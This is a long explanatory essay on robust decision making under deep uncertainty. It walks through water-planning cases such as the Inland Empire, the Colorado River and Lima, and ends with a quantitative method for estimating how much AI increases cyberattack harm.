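A table gives firmer evidence about where an option fails than about which option is best. Option A prevents only 10 units of harm in a sudden leap, however the planner counts the scenarios. The planner can then ask why A fails there and whether a change would help. Suppose a safeguard would lower A's score by 5 units in each of the other two scenarios but raise its score in a sudden leap to 35. The revised option scores 85, 55 and 35. Its average rises to 58.3 and its maximum regret falls to 15, the best of the three options on both measures. B still has the best worst case, but its lead over A shrinks from 35 units to 10.

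Another fix is to let the funder change course as it learns more. Convergence Analysis suggests that a robust strategy will probably be a set of if-then plans, one for each scenario. If a funder could wait to see which scenario occurs before choosing the best option, the average in the original example would be (90 + 70 + 45) / 3 = 68.3, compared with 53.3 for choosing A now. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay lowers the result by less than 15 units and the options remain available. Martin, Bullock and Katzke make a similar argument for defaulting to cooperative development under uncertainty, because it is easier to switch from than the other two strategies. The argument is weaker if a sudden leap would leave no time to switch.

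Filling in the cells also gives critics something specific to challenge. Someone may accept that a joint research centre would help Europe in an arms race but doubt that it could be ready before a takeoff. That disagreement concerns one cell, and evidence on how long such centres take to build could help resolve it. CFG could make such challenges easier by publishing each evaluator's marks for all the options, including the rejected ones. Planners can fill in such a table by hand for five scenarios, but they need a computer model to search thousands of futures for failures nobody thought to include.

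## How does robust decision making work?

Robust decision making (RDM) does this kind of search with a computer model. Analysts run a plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find the ones in which it fails, and revise it. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organization, developed the method for long-term problems. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, instead of asking what the future will bring.

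Robust decision making is designed for deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the values at stake. Most quantitative planning starts with a best estimate of the future and recommends the plan that does best if that estimate is right. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) acknowledges that this works well when the predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise the parties may argue about the forecast and never get to the plan, or adopt a plan that fails when the forecast turns out wrong.

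RDM starts with a plan and looks for futures in which it would fail. Two managers who disagree about the chance of a long drought may still agree that their plan would fail in one, and they can discuss what to do about it.

### Setting up the problem

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water wholesale and treats wastewater in a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 it got just over half its water from the local groundwater basin, a third from imports and about 1 per cent from recycled wastewater. In its long-range plan that year, the agency aimed to raise groundwater use by 75 per cent and recycling more than sixfold by 2025. The plan didn't account for climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped the agency test it.

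Decision-makers and analysts begin an RDM analysis by drawing up four lists together. The agency's managers and local stakeholders worked on their lists in a series of workshops.

| List | Inland Empire analysis |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties | Weather, delays to recycling and groundwater projects, how much rain reaches the groundwater, water use in new developments, the climate's effect on imports, future costs |
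| Policy levers | Store more water for dry years, recycle sooner, capture storm water, help customers use less |
| Relationships | A computer model of the region's water flows |
| Measure of success | Total cost of supplying water and covering shortages up to 2040 |

For the weather, scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research combined projections from 21 climate models. By 2030, summers in the region were almost certain to be warmer, by 0.1 to 2 degrees Celsius. Winter precipitation could rise by roughly 10 per cent but was more likely to fall, by as much as 20 per cent. The scientists turned these ranges into hundreds of possible sequences of monthly weather.

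### Running the plan through 200 futures

Each run of the model combines one weather sequence with one value for every other uncertainty, and calculates what the plan would cost in that future. Nobody can run every combination, since six uncertainties with ten values each would make a million combinations. The RAND team used a statistical sample of 200 futures that covered the plausible combinations efficiently.

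RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) reports the results in present value, which converts future costs into today's money. The researchers priced shortages at about 2.5 times the current cost of imports, because the agency would have to buy extra water in a drought. In one future, supplying water cost $3.4 billion and shortages cost $1.9 billion, for a total of $5.3 billion.

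The agency considered any total cost above $3.75 billion unacceptable. This limit was 20 per cent above the cost it expected if all its planning assumptions held. The existing plan went over the limit in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

The 60 per cent failure rate depends on which futures the team included, so it isn't the plan's chance of failing. All 200 futures had declining precipitation, and the plan had already performed well in the model when the climate stayed the same or became wetter. If the team had added 200 futures with an unchanged or wetter climate, and the plan had stayed under the limit in all of them, the failure rate would have been 30 per cent. An average over hand-written scenarios depends on the choice of scenarios in the same way.

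### Finding what the failures have in common

A manager can't do much with a list of 120 bad futures, so the next step, scenario discovery, is to find a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. An example is "rainfall drops by at least 10 per cent and demand grows by at least 20 per cent". *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) introduced the idea in work on California's water.

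Analysts judge a description by two main measures:

coverage = failures that fit the description / all failures

density = failures that fit the description / all futures that fit it

The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with all the futures and cuts away a thin slice at one end of one input's range, choosing the slice whose removal raises the density most. It then repeats this on the remaining futures.

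Suppose a town's water plan fails whenever the percentage fall in rainfall plus half the percentage growth in demand is 25 or more. The analysts don't know this rule. They test the plan in 25 futures, which combine a fall in rainfall of 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent with growth in demand of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent. The plan fails in ten of them. The algorithm could then make the following cuts.

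| Fall in rainfall | Growth in demand | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | 25 | 10 | 40% | 100% |
| At least 5% | Any | 20 | 10 | 50% | 100% |
| At least 5% | At least 10% | 16 | 10 | 63% | 100% |
| At least 10% | At least 10% | 12 | 9 | 75% | 90% |
| At least 10% | At least 20% | 9 | 8 | 89% | 80% |
| At least 15% | At least 20% | 6 | 6 | 100% | 60% |

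The first two cuts remove only successes. After that, every cut also loses some failures, so density rises while coverage falls. The algorithm can draw only rectangles, but the true boundary of failure here is a diagonal line, because a large fall in rainfall can cause failure even when demand grows only a little. No pair of ranges can therefore get both density and coverage to 100 per cent.

The user chooses where to stop, and also has to consider how easy the description is to understand. Lempert (2012), in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, gives an example with 384 combinations of assumptions about low-carbon technology. The aim was to find when a US climate target would become very expensive. The algorithm offered three descriptions, based on poor progress in one or more technologies:

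| Technologies in the description | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | 40% | 100% |
| Carbon capture and transport | 65% | 81% |
| Carbon capture, transport and buildings | 94% | 58% |

A planner who wants early warning of failures should favour coverage, because a description that misses 42 per cent of them leaves many unwatched. Density matters more when the planner must justify an expensive safeguard, because high density means the safeguard would rarely be wasted.

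The algorithm can also find patterns that are only accidents of the sample. In a run shown in *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the EMA Workbench software, it picked out 45 of 882 futures, all of them cases of interest. But it needed six conditions to describe them, and it missed about half of the 89 cases of interest. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) lists this overfitting among the algorithm's drawbacks and describes a statistical test that analysts can apply to each condition.

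For example, suppose 18 of the 20 futures that fit a description are failures, and dropping the description's condition on import prices would lower the density from 90 to 80 per cent. If import prices made no difference, a group of 20 futures would still contain 18 or more failures about 21 per cent of the time. The analyst should therefore drop that condition.

### What would defeat the Inland Empire's plan

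Using scenario discovery, Lempert and colleagues found that high costs were likely in the Inland Empire when three things happened together: precipitation fell by more than 10 per cent, climate change cut water imports heavily, and the amount of rain seeping into the groundwater basin fell by more than 3 per cent. They expect the plan to do reasonably well otherwise.

That reassurance seems too strong. If the three conditions were independent, each would have to hold in about 84 per cent of the futures for all three to hold in 120 of the 200. A combination of three fairly severe conditions probably wasn't that common, so the plan probably also failed in many futures that don't fit the description. Neither of RAND's two summaries gives the coverage, which would settle the question. Managers can still use the description to decide what to watch, but they shouldn't assume they are safe whenever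 one of the conditions is absent.

### Repairing the plan

The RAND team compared the existing plan with eight revised ones. Four were static: the agency would make some improvements at the start and change nothing else until 2040. Under the other four, which were adaptive, the agency would track the gap between available supply and demand. If the five-year average of that gap fell below a set level, the agency would capture more storm water and do more to help customers save water.

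| Plan | Futures over the cost limit, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Existing plan, never updated | Nearly 120 |
| Existing plan with updates | About 30 |
| Faster recycling and more dry-year storage, with updates | 25 |
| All improvements now, never updated | Almost none |

The first two plans begin with the same actions. The ability to respond later removed 72 per cent of the high-cost outcomes, according to *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change* (2010).

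Part of this gain comes from comparing against a plan that never changes. Water agencies generally update their plans every few years, so the Inland Empire would hardly have followed its 2005 plan until 2040 while reserves ran down. But an agency that agrees on a trigger in advance has less room to put off an unpopular decision, and it can use the model to check whether the trigger comes early enough. If new storm-water basins take eight years to build and the reserves run out five years after the trigger, the agency has to set the trigger at a higher reserve level.

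Making all the improvements at once was the safest option in the model. It also looked cheap, because the agency expected many local supplies to cost less than imports in the future. But RAND points out that such an aggressive programme could take too much staff time and political capital, which the model didn't count. Lacking better cost data, Lempert and colleagues ranked the plans by how hard they would be to carry out. The agency chose faster recycling and more dry-year storage, with updates, to balance difficulty and risk. Its managers still weighed the two by judgement, though they now had a calculated result for risk.

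Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a related method, plans a sequence of actions around tipping points, the conditions under which an action stops meeting its goal. Suppose a town's sea wall works until the sea has risen by 30 centimetres, after which the town needs a barrier. It will reach that point in 60 years if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, or in 30 years at twice that rate. The town doesn't have to predict the date, but if the barrier takes 15 years to build, the town must start building when the sea has risen by 15 centimetres to be ready in the faster case. RDM concentrates on finding the conditions in which a plan fails, while adaptive pathways concentrate on the order and timing of the actions that follow. Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016) compare the two methods in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*. Planners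 can also combine them by using scenario discovery to find the tipping points, as Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery* notes.

### Bringing probabilities in last

RDM doesn't require planners to agree on probabilities at the start, but it can show them how likely a bad future would have to be before a safeguard is worth its cost. If W is the money wasted when the bad future doesn't arrive and S is the net saving when it does, the safeguard pays if

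probability of the bad future > W / (W + S)

For instance, if a safeguard saves $30 million when it is needed and wastes $10 million when it isn't, it pays to install it if the probability of needing it is above 25 per cent. Two managers who put that probability at 40 and 70 per cent disagree about the climate, but both should choose the safeguard.

In an earlier round of the Inland Empire analysis, the break-even point for investing in more efficient water use was also 25 per cent, and the best available estimate of the dry scenario's probability was 30 per cent. Lempert concluded that none of the static plans seemed robust, because extra investment protected the agency in the dry scenario but left it with too much water in better conditions. The team therefore designed the adaptive plans and ran the analysis again.

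Some break-even calculations concern human behaviour. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks, and wanted to know if this would save taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain inputs over thousands of runs and found that the two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would compensate.

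The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay the uninsured nothing. Lempert and colleagues report that almost any other assumption about compensation would have reversed that conclusion. Members therefore only had to decide whether Congress could realistically be expected to pay nothing after a huge attack, without predicting what it would do.

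### What separates RDM from a hand-filled table

In a table like the one by the Centre for Future Generations, experts judge how well each option would do in each scenario. In RDM, a model calculates this, and anyone with the model can change an assumption and run it again. A critic can trace a disputed number back to the assumption that produced it, though the results can still be wrong.

RDM also produces its scenarios differently. Planners who write scenarios by hand often pick the two driving forces they consider most important and uncertain, then combine them into four futures, so they have to decide what matters before they test anything. In RDM, the search identifies the important inputs, so the analysis can correct the planners' expectations. The Inland Empire's managers could have named drought as a danger without a computer, but they would have found it much harder to recognize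 that moderate losses in rainfall, imports and groundwater would be dangerous in combination.

The scenarios are specific to the plan the analysts tested. A different plan fails in different futures, so the analysts have to repeat the search after every major revision. This takes more work than reusing a standard set of scenarios, but it partly avoids testing options on the same scenarios that suggested them.

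### What the analysts still choose

The threshold for failure affects both the number of failures and their apparent cause. In the invented town, raising the failure point from 25 to 30 would cut the number of failures from ten to six. The first round of the Inland Empire analysis counted any future with a water shortage as a failure, and the later one used total cost. Low precipitation and poor groundwater recharge were conditions for failure in both rounds, but the third condition was missed recycling targets in the first round and reduced imports in the later one. Managers who saw only one round might have watched the wrong part of their system, although the rounds also compared different plans.

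A threshold also hides the size of each failure. A future that costs $3.76 billion counts the same as one that costs $5.3 billion, much as a risk matrix gives very different hazards the same level. Analysts can reduce this problem by repeating the search with a higher limit or by measuring failure as regret.

The ranges of the inputs matter too. If the town's analysts had considered falls in rainfall of no more than 10 per cent, they would have run 15 futures, found three failures and reported a failure rate of 20 per cent instead of 40. The plan would have looked safer only because they had left out the worst droughts. Wide ranges are more cautious, but they can fill the results with futures that nobody finds plausible.

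The hardest choice is the model, because a search can find only the failures that the model can produce. Lempert cites a survey of 22 scenario studies. None of the studies that used simulation models considered surprises. If an earthquake could cut the canal that brings imported water to the region, but the model has no variable for earthquakes, the agency won't find that failure no matter how many times it runs the model.

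## What has robust decision making achieved in water and climate planning?

RDM can succeed in three ways. Planners can use the analysis, it can change what they decide, and the new plan can lead to better results. The Inland Empire's managers used RAND's results and revised their plan, so the first two are possible. Better results are much harder to show, because plans for reservoirs and sea walls run for decades and nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The Colorado River has one of the longest records, from a large RDM study in 2012 to a 2026 federal decision based on similar methods.

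### A warning on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico. The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River’s next 10 years* reports that a 1922 compact granted 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) of water a year to the Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same amount to the Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada). One acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 maf.

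These claims add up to 16.5 maf. The river's natural flow (what it would carry without dams and diversions) averaged 12.1 maf from 2016 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). This is the final environmental review of new rules for the river's two largest reservoirs, whose dams the bureau, a federal agency, runs.

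In 2010 the bureau and the seven states began the Basin Study, which examined supply and demand over the next 50 years, and RAND helped them apply RDM. They combined streamflow sequences from historical records, evidence of ancient climates and climate models with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate. This gave 23,508 futures. One failure they looked for was Lake Mead, the main reservoir for the Lower Basin, falling below 1,000 feet above sea level.

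Scenario discovery, the search for what failures have in common, showed that the Lower Basin was vulnerable if the river's flow averaged both less than 15 maf over the long term and less than 13 maf over an eight-year drought. Both conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so people could take the danger seriously without accepting a climate projection.

The participants then assembled four packages of measures. One focused on reliable supply, one focused on the environment, one combined all the measures in those two, and one included only the measures they shared. In the model, a manager added the next measure on the list whenever reservoir levels or recent flows fell below a trigger. In futures with declining supply, the reliability package and the all-inclusive one left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years, at a cost of $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental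 package cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) lists urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination as consistently effective options.

The states and the Bureau of Reclamation clearly used the analysis, but it was not meant to commit them to anything. Slides on the bureau's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2013) describe it as a planning study that "does not result in any decisions". The region later developed some of the measures that had looked good in most futures.

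The drought arrived almost at once, and from 2012 to 2021 the river averaged 11.8 maf, the driest ten years on record up to then. In 2015 Evan Bloom, one of the RAND researchers, extended the analysis and estimated that if conditions stayed about as dry as they were, the basin would need 2.1 maf a year of new supply or savings by 2030. Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply was about 30 per cent or more, the study's measures would probably not be enough, and the region would have to consider bigger changes such as new water prices and markets.

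By August 2026, Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream, together held 12.5 million acre-feet. Their combined storage had not been so low since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963, according to the Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026). The Basin Study had identified this danger 14 years earlier, but the river's managers did not do enough about it. The department concedes that the actions of the past two decades were "not sufficiently robust" to stop the decline.

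### From a study to operating rules

The main rules for sharing and storing the Colorado River's water dated from 2007 and expired in 2026. To design their replacements, the Bureau of Reclamation used decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), the family of methods that includes robust decision making (RDM). *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the bureau's draft review, describes this as the basin's first use of DMDU for an actual decision covering many resources, from water deliveries to fish and air quality.

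The bureau simulated each set of rules in 1,200 futures, which combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. It defined robustness as the share of futures in which a set of rules met a stated goal. It then used PRIM, the slicing algorithm, to find the river flow below which each set of rules was likely to fail.

The analysis also influenced which rules the bureau considered. In November 2023, the bureau opened a website where anyone could design operating rules and test them in thousands of futures. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies. The bureau reports that the site played a major role in shaping one of the alternatives in its review, Maximum Operational Flexibility, which builds on a proposal from conservation groups. The bureau and two federal wildlife and parks agencies also used the site to help set the goals behind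 another alternative, Enhanced Coordination.

These two alternatives protected Lake Powell best. The percentages below are shares of futures in which a lake stays above its critical level from 2027 through 2039. The last column gives a threshold for average natural flow from 2027 to 2036. If the flow is at or below that threshold, Lake Powell would probably fall under its critical level at least once.

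| Alternative | Largest planned cut in deliveries | Powell above 3,500 feet | Mead above 975 feet | Flow that endangers Powell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 maf | 4% | 32% | 19.6 maf |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 maf | 19% | 62% | 11.9 maf |
| Supply Driven, proportional cuts | 2.1 maf | 35% | 81% | 12.5 maf |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 maf | 81% | 74% | 9.3 maf |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 maf | 94% | 77% | 8.1 maf |
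| Preferred Alternative, as modelled | 3.6 maf | 58% | 72% | 10.1 maf |

The cuts fall on the Lower Basin and include assumed reductions for Mexico. Powell's critical level matters because at 3,490 feet its dam can no longer generate power and may not be able to release water reliably.

The two alternatives' success was partly to be expected, because their designers had used the same river model later used to test them. This made the test less independent than it looks. CFG had the same problem when it judged its policy options on the scenarios the options came from, though it is much harder to tailor a plan to a search through thousands of flow sequences than to five written scenarios.

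### Where the analysis was decisive and where it wasn't

The table is strong evidence against returning to the operating practice from before 2007, which is roughly what No Action means. Under those rules, Lake Powell would be in danger at any average flow up to 19.6 maf, and every ten-year period since 1906 has been drier than that.

Keeping the most recent rules would also be risky. The bureau found that, under those rules, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged no more over the next decade than the 12.1 million acre-feet a year it averaged from 2016 to 2025. Anyone defending the rules therefore has to argue that the next decade will be wetter than the last.

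Choosing among the stricter alternatives is harder. The department picked the Preferred Alternative, although two others protect Lake Powell in many more futures. It argues that its choice balances protecting the reservoirs with limiting harm to water users, since the other protective alternatives impose larger average cuts. Robustness scores can inform that choice, but how to weigh the two aims is a value judgement.

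If we treat the flow thresholds as exact, the Preferred Alternative and Maximum Operational Flexibility both protect Lake Powell when the average flow is above 10.1 maf, and both fail at 8.1 maf or less. They differ only in between, so the choice depends on how likely flows in that range are. Suppose the chance of a decade with an average flow in that range is 12 per cent, and keeping Lake Powell above its critical level would be worth $10 billion. The stricter rules would then be worth up to $1.2 billion in extra cost. Someone who puts the chance at 3 per cent should pay no more than $300 million.

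The bureau makes a similar judgement in words, without giving such a probability. It considers the Preferred Alternative "reasonably unlikely to be vulnerable" over the next ten years because the river has never averaged as little as 10.1 maf over a decade. But it also expects the decade to 2026 to set a new record low of about 11.5 maf, which would cut the margin between the driest decade and the 10.1 maf threshold from 1.7 to 1.4 maf. Past flows are a poor guide to what is unlikely when the record low keeps falling.

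No alternative performs well in the driest futures, where the river averages less than 10 maf. In those futures, Lake Mead is below 975 feet in 49 per cent of months under the Preferred Alternative and 56 per cent under Maximum Operational Flexibility. A search can show that every existing option is inadequate, but people still have to propose a better one.

The rules the bureau tested also differ somewhat from those the department adopted. The Preferred Alternative is a ten-year framework that sets outer limits, such as cuts of up to 3.0 maf for the Lower Basin states, and leaves the details to operating guidelines that the department will normally issue every two years. To test it, the bureau had to assume how officials would fill in those details. The department says it is not adopting the specific volumes or shares of cuts that the bureau assumed. The 58 per cent in the table therefore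 describes one way of running the framework, and a government more hesitant to make cuts could do worse.

Two-year guidelines allow the plan to adapt. But if forecasts show Lake Powell falling below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000, the framework calls for consultation about further action without specifying it in advance. The Inland Empire's trigger was stronger because its managers knew what they would do when reserves fell below the set level.

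### A dispute over shares

The seven states failed to agree on new rules despite years of shared modelling. The Lower Basin states wanted mandatory cuts across the whole basin. The Upper Basin states replied that their users already suffer shortages whenever the snowpack is poor, and that operations should follow the river's actual supply.

A model can help establish how much water the basin must save, but not who should give it up. Suppose the states need to save 3 maf a year. If the Lower Basin bears the whole cut, it loses 40 per cent of its 7.5 maf allotment. If the two basins share the cut equally, each loses 20 per cent. Planners can use the model to estimate how either arrangement would affect reservoirs, farms and cities, but it can't determine which is fair or what the 1922 compact requires.

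How a plan divides cuts among water users can also affect how well it works. The bureau tested two versions of the Supply Driven alternative. In one, users with the oldest water rights lose water last, while in the other the cuts are closer to proportional. The first keeps Lake Mead above 975 feet in 69 per cent of futures and the second in 81 per cent. The bureau attributes the gap to how each version interacts with the bureau's assumptions about users storing conserved water in the lake. An analyst can tell the states about this difference, but a state with old rights may still prefer the first version, even though it puts the lake at greater risk.

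RDM grew out of disputes in which people disagree about the future but could accept the same plan. The Colorado River states could agree completely about future flows and still want opposite plans, because each would like the others to make the cuts. Better information may make a state less willing to compromise, by showing it more clearly what it would lose.

In late 2026 the dispute was moving to the courts. Hager (2026), in *There's a new Colorado River plan after years of negotiations*, reported that the federal proposal spared the Upper Basin states mandatory cuts for now. On 21 August the department adopted the framework and issued guidelines for 2027 and 2028. By September Nevada was suing over the federal plan, according to Thakore (2026) in *Everyone loses if the Colorado River compact heads to Supreme Court*. The states' old agreements expired on 1 October.

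The framework still allows the states to reach a deal later. California's river commissioner, JB Hamby, stressed in July that it didn't end their negotiations, and the department has promised to give priority to any agreement they reach. But the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), published in December, describes the river's governance as having collapsed, with judges' decisions replacing bargaining between the states.

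It would be unfair to blame the analysis for this failure. The department reports that the interior secretary brought all seven governors together several times, the first such meetings in modern history, and they still didn't agree. The modelling did give the government a tested set of limits to impose when the talks broke down. Audubon (2026) and its conservation partners welcomed the modelling in their comments on the draft, saying it showed that relying on temporary crisis measures was not a viable long-term strategy.

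### Savings in Lima and earlier deadlines in London

Lima's water utility faced a simpler problem, because one organization controlled the plan. It had a long list of expensive projects to secure the city's supply, and a World Bank team helped it test them against many combinations of climate and demand. *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra et al., 2015) reports that the utility didn't need every project to provide reliable water. It could save about 25 per cent of the investment cost, or more than $600 million, and postpone lower-priority projects.

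This is good evidence that RDM can change a plan, and it shows that robustness doesn't always mean spending more. The savings are an estimate from a model, however, and they depend on how long the utility can do without the projects. If it has to build $600 million worth of them ten years late, then at a discount rate of 5 per cent the delay saves

600 × (1 − 1 / 1.05^10) = about $230 million

in today's money. The full $600 million is a real saving only if Lima never needs the projects. A severe drought in the meantime could cost more than the delay saved.

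London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, shows how regular reviews can change a long-term plan, though it is closer to adaptive pathways than to RDM. The UK's Environment Agency adopted it in 2012 with a schedule of reviews and a list of indicators to monitor, such as sea level. The original plan called for higher defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 2065. After the ten-year review, the agency brought that deadline forward to 2050.

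The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans flood protection and freshwater supply for the Netherlands, reviews its main strategies every six years. The first review, in 2020, kept the overall course and made adjustments. The British change is stronger evidence for the value of scheduled reviews. It gave riverside owners and councils 15 years less to prepare, and an agency without a scheduled review might have put off such unwelcome news.

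Neither example shows that the adaptive plan prevented a flood. An agency with a conventional plan could also have checked new sea-level data and moved its deadline, but a scheduled review has the advantage of requiring the agency to check the data.

### Time, skills and money

The Colorado analysis took a lot of work, even for an agency that already had a detailed model of the river. The bureau first applied these methods in 2012, then funded several research projects before using them for a decision. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (Smith, Zagona and colleagues, 2022) argued for continuing that research ten years after the Basin Study.

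States, tribes and other agencies also needed training to interpret the results, so the bureau's modellers gave six webinars in 2023. From May 2024, specialists met to define acceptable performance for each of 17 resources, holding three to six meetings per resource, or 51 to 102 in total. They produced more than 100 analyses of robustness and vulnerability, using separate models for subjects such as electricity, water temperature, dust and an invasive fish.

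Any serious method would have required some of this effort. The meetings also produced a benefit: according to the Bureau of Reclamation, they yielded performance measures for resources that may have had none before. But a small agency with no model and two analysts couldn't copy the process. Bhave and colleagues (2016) reviewed barriers to RDM in the developing world and found that applications there were rare, which makes Lima an exception.

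Many applications are demonstrations and don't lead to a decision. For example, in 2016 Edmundo Molina-Perez used RDM to test seven international policies of carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 12 climate scenarios, each with 300 combinations of assumptions about technology. No policy did best in all of them, and in many futures a carbon tax reduced emissions too slowly to meet the Paris climate targets. These findings are useful, but the study was academic, and no government or fund had committed to acting on it.

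The bureau describes DMDU as widely accepted in academic research and cites just two examples of its use in decision support elsewhere, one of them RAND's work on terrorism insurance. These were illustrations rather than a full count, so the true number is certainly higher. The methods have more support among water suppliers. The Water Utility Climate Alliance, a group of ten large US utilities, has recommended them as best practice for long-term planning.

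### Do the chosen futures decide the result?

A common objection to RDM is that a plan's success rate depends on which futures the analysts include, as it did in the Inland Empire. The bureau accepts that ordinary risk percentages have this weakness, and its own robustness scores have it too.

The bureau replies that it uses the scores to compare alternatives, not to predict success. This is partly right, because adding wet futures in which every alternative succeeds would raise all the scores without changing their order. But the order could change if the added futures suited some alternatives better than others.

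The bureau also argues that its flow thresholds don't depend on having the correct set of futures. They are sturdier than the percentages, but the choice of futures can still move them. In the draft, the bureau set each threshold so that about 90 per cent of the futures above it were successes. Here is an invented example:

| Average flow | Futures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 maf or more | 100 | 90 |
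| 11 to 12 maf | 40 | 26 |

The threshold is 12 maf, because 90 of the 100 futures above it succeed. Above 11 maf, 116 of 140 succeed, or 83 per cent. If the analyst adds 100 very wet futures, all successes, the rate above 11 maf rises to 216 out of 240, or 90 per cent, so the threshold drops to 11. The plan then appears to withstand a drier river, although neither the plan nor the river has changed.

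Analysts can avoid this by reporting the success rate within narrow bands of flow. In the example, 26 of the 40 futures between 11 and 12 maf succeed, or 65 per cent. Adding wet futures outside that band does not change the rate.

Another objection is that refusing to state probabilities, as in a table of scenarios, only hides them. The bureau says it leaves them out because probabilistic projections in earlier planning didn't convey the real risks and contributed to insufficient protection against the drought. It has been investing in better predictions since 2004, with limited improvement.

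That experience is a good argument against relying on a single set of probabilities, but not against using probabilities at all. The earlier projections may have failed because they included too few dry futures, and planners could have corrected that by considering a wider range of flows while still using probabilities. A sensible compromise is to introduce probabilities last, as RAND did for the Inland Empire, and publish how the choice among the remaining plans changes under several estimates of the odds.

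### Nothing to compare the results with

There is strong evidence that people use these analyses, and there are several credible cases in which the work changed a plan or the options under discussion, but there is almost no evidence that it led to better outcomes. Outcomes on the Colorado River are hard to attribute to the planning method because there is no comparable river where a different method was used. If the reservoirs recover by 2036, the cause may be a run of snowy winters, and if they fall further, they might have fallen faster under other rules. Lima and London have the same problem.

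Planners could fill part of the gap before 2060. In 2036, the bureau could run the river's flows from the previous ten years through its model under every alternative it rejected, and compare the resulting reservoir levels and cuts with what actually happened. It could do the same today with the Basin Study's four packages and the flows since 2012. The results would still depend on the model, but they would be based on measured flows instead of hypothetical ones.

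Such a comparison would test the plan rather than RDM itself, because planners using a conventional approach might have chosen the same rules. To test RDM, researchers could give similar teams the same past planning problem, with only the information available at the time, and randomly assign some of them to use the method. They could then simulate how each team's plan would have performed in the weather that followed. Each river basin would provide only one weather history, so the experiment would need many different basins, but it would take months instead of decades.

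## Can AI risk be modelled well enough to replace the scorecard?

The Bureau of Reclamation could test rules for the Colorado River because its model calculates how a release from Lake Powell affects the water level in Lake Mead. A funder who wants to test AI interventions the same way needs a model that estimates how much an action, such as filtering a chatbot's answers, changes harm. Researchers have built such models for small parts of the problem, including cyberattacks and the speed of AI progress.

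### Breaking a cyberattack into steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to estimate the harm that AI adds to a particular kind of attack. They first choose which scenarios to model. In their cyber example, the types of attacker, target and method combine in 560 ways, so they keep only a few, judging by past attacks, plausibility and how AI could help. For each scenario they multiply four quantities:

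annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the chance of success is also a product. Here is an invented attack with three steps:

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per attacker a year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of getting into the network | 50% | 60% | 1.2 times |
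| Chance of running harmful code there | 20% | 40% | 2 times |
| Chance of collecting a ransom | 40% | 40% | None |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 times |
| Annual harm | $40 million | $190 million | 4.75 times |

Without AI, running the code is the step most likely to stop the attack. AI raises the chance of success at this step from 20 to 40 per cent, which by itself doubles the harm. Raising the chance of getting into the network by the same 20 points, from 50 to 70 per cent, would increase the harm by only 40 per cent. A defence that brought the chance of running the code back down to 20 per cent would prevent about $95 million in harm a year, which a funder can compare with the cost of the defence.

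Murray and colleagues fill in the column without AI using incident reports, past cases and historical rates. For the column with AI, they ask experts to suppose that a given task from a benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI systems, is the hardest an AI system can solve. The experts then estimate how likely attackers with access to that system would be to complete this step. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, giving a best guess and a range each time. The process is a modified Delphi study, with two rounds of estimates and a group discussion in between. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and recalculates the harm, which produces a range of results instead of one figure.

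When a developer releases a better AI system, analysts can estimate the new risk from its benchmark score without consulting the experts again. But once AI systems can solve every task in the benchmark, the score can't reflect further progress, and the analysts need harder tasks and new answers from the experts.

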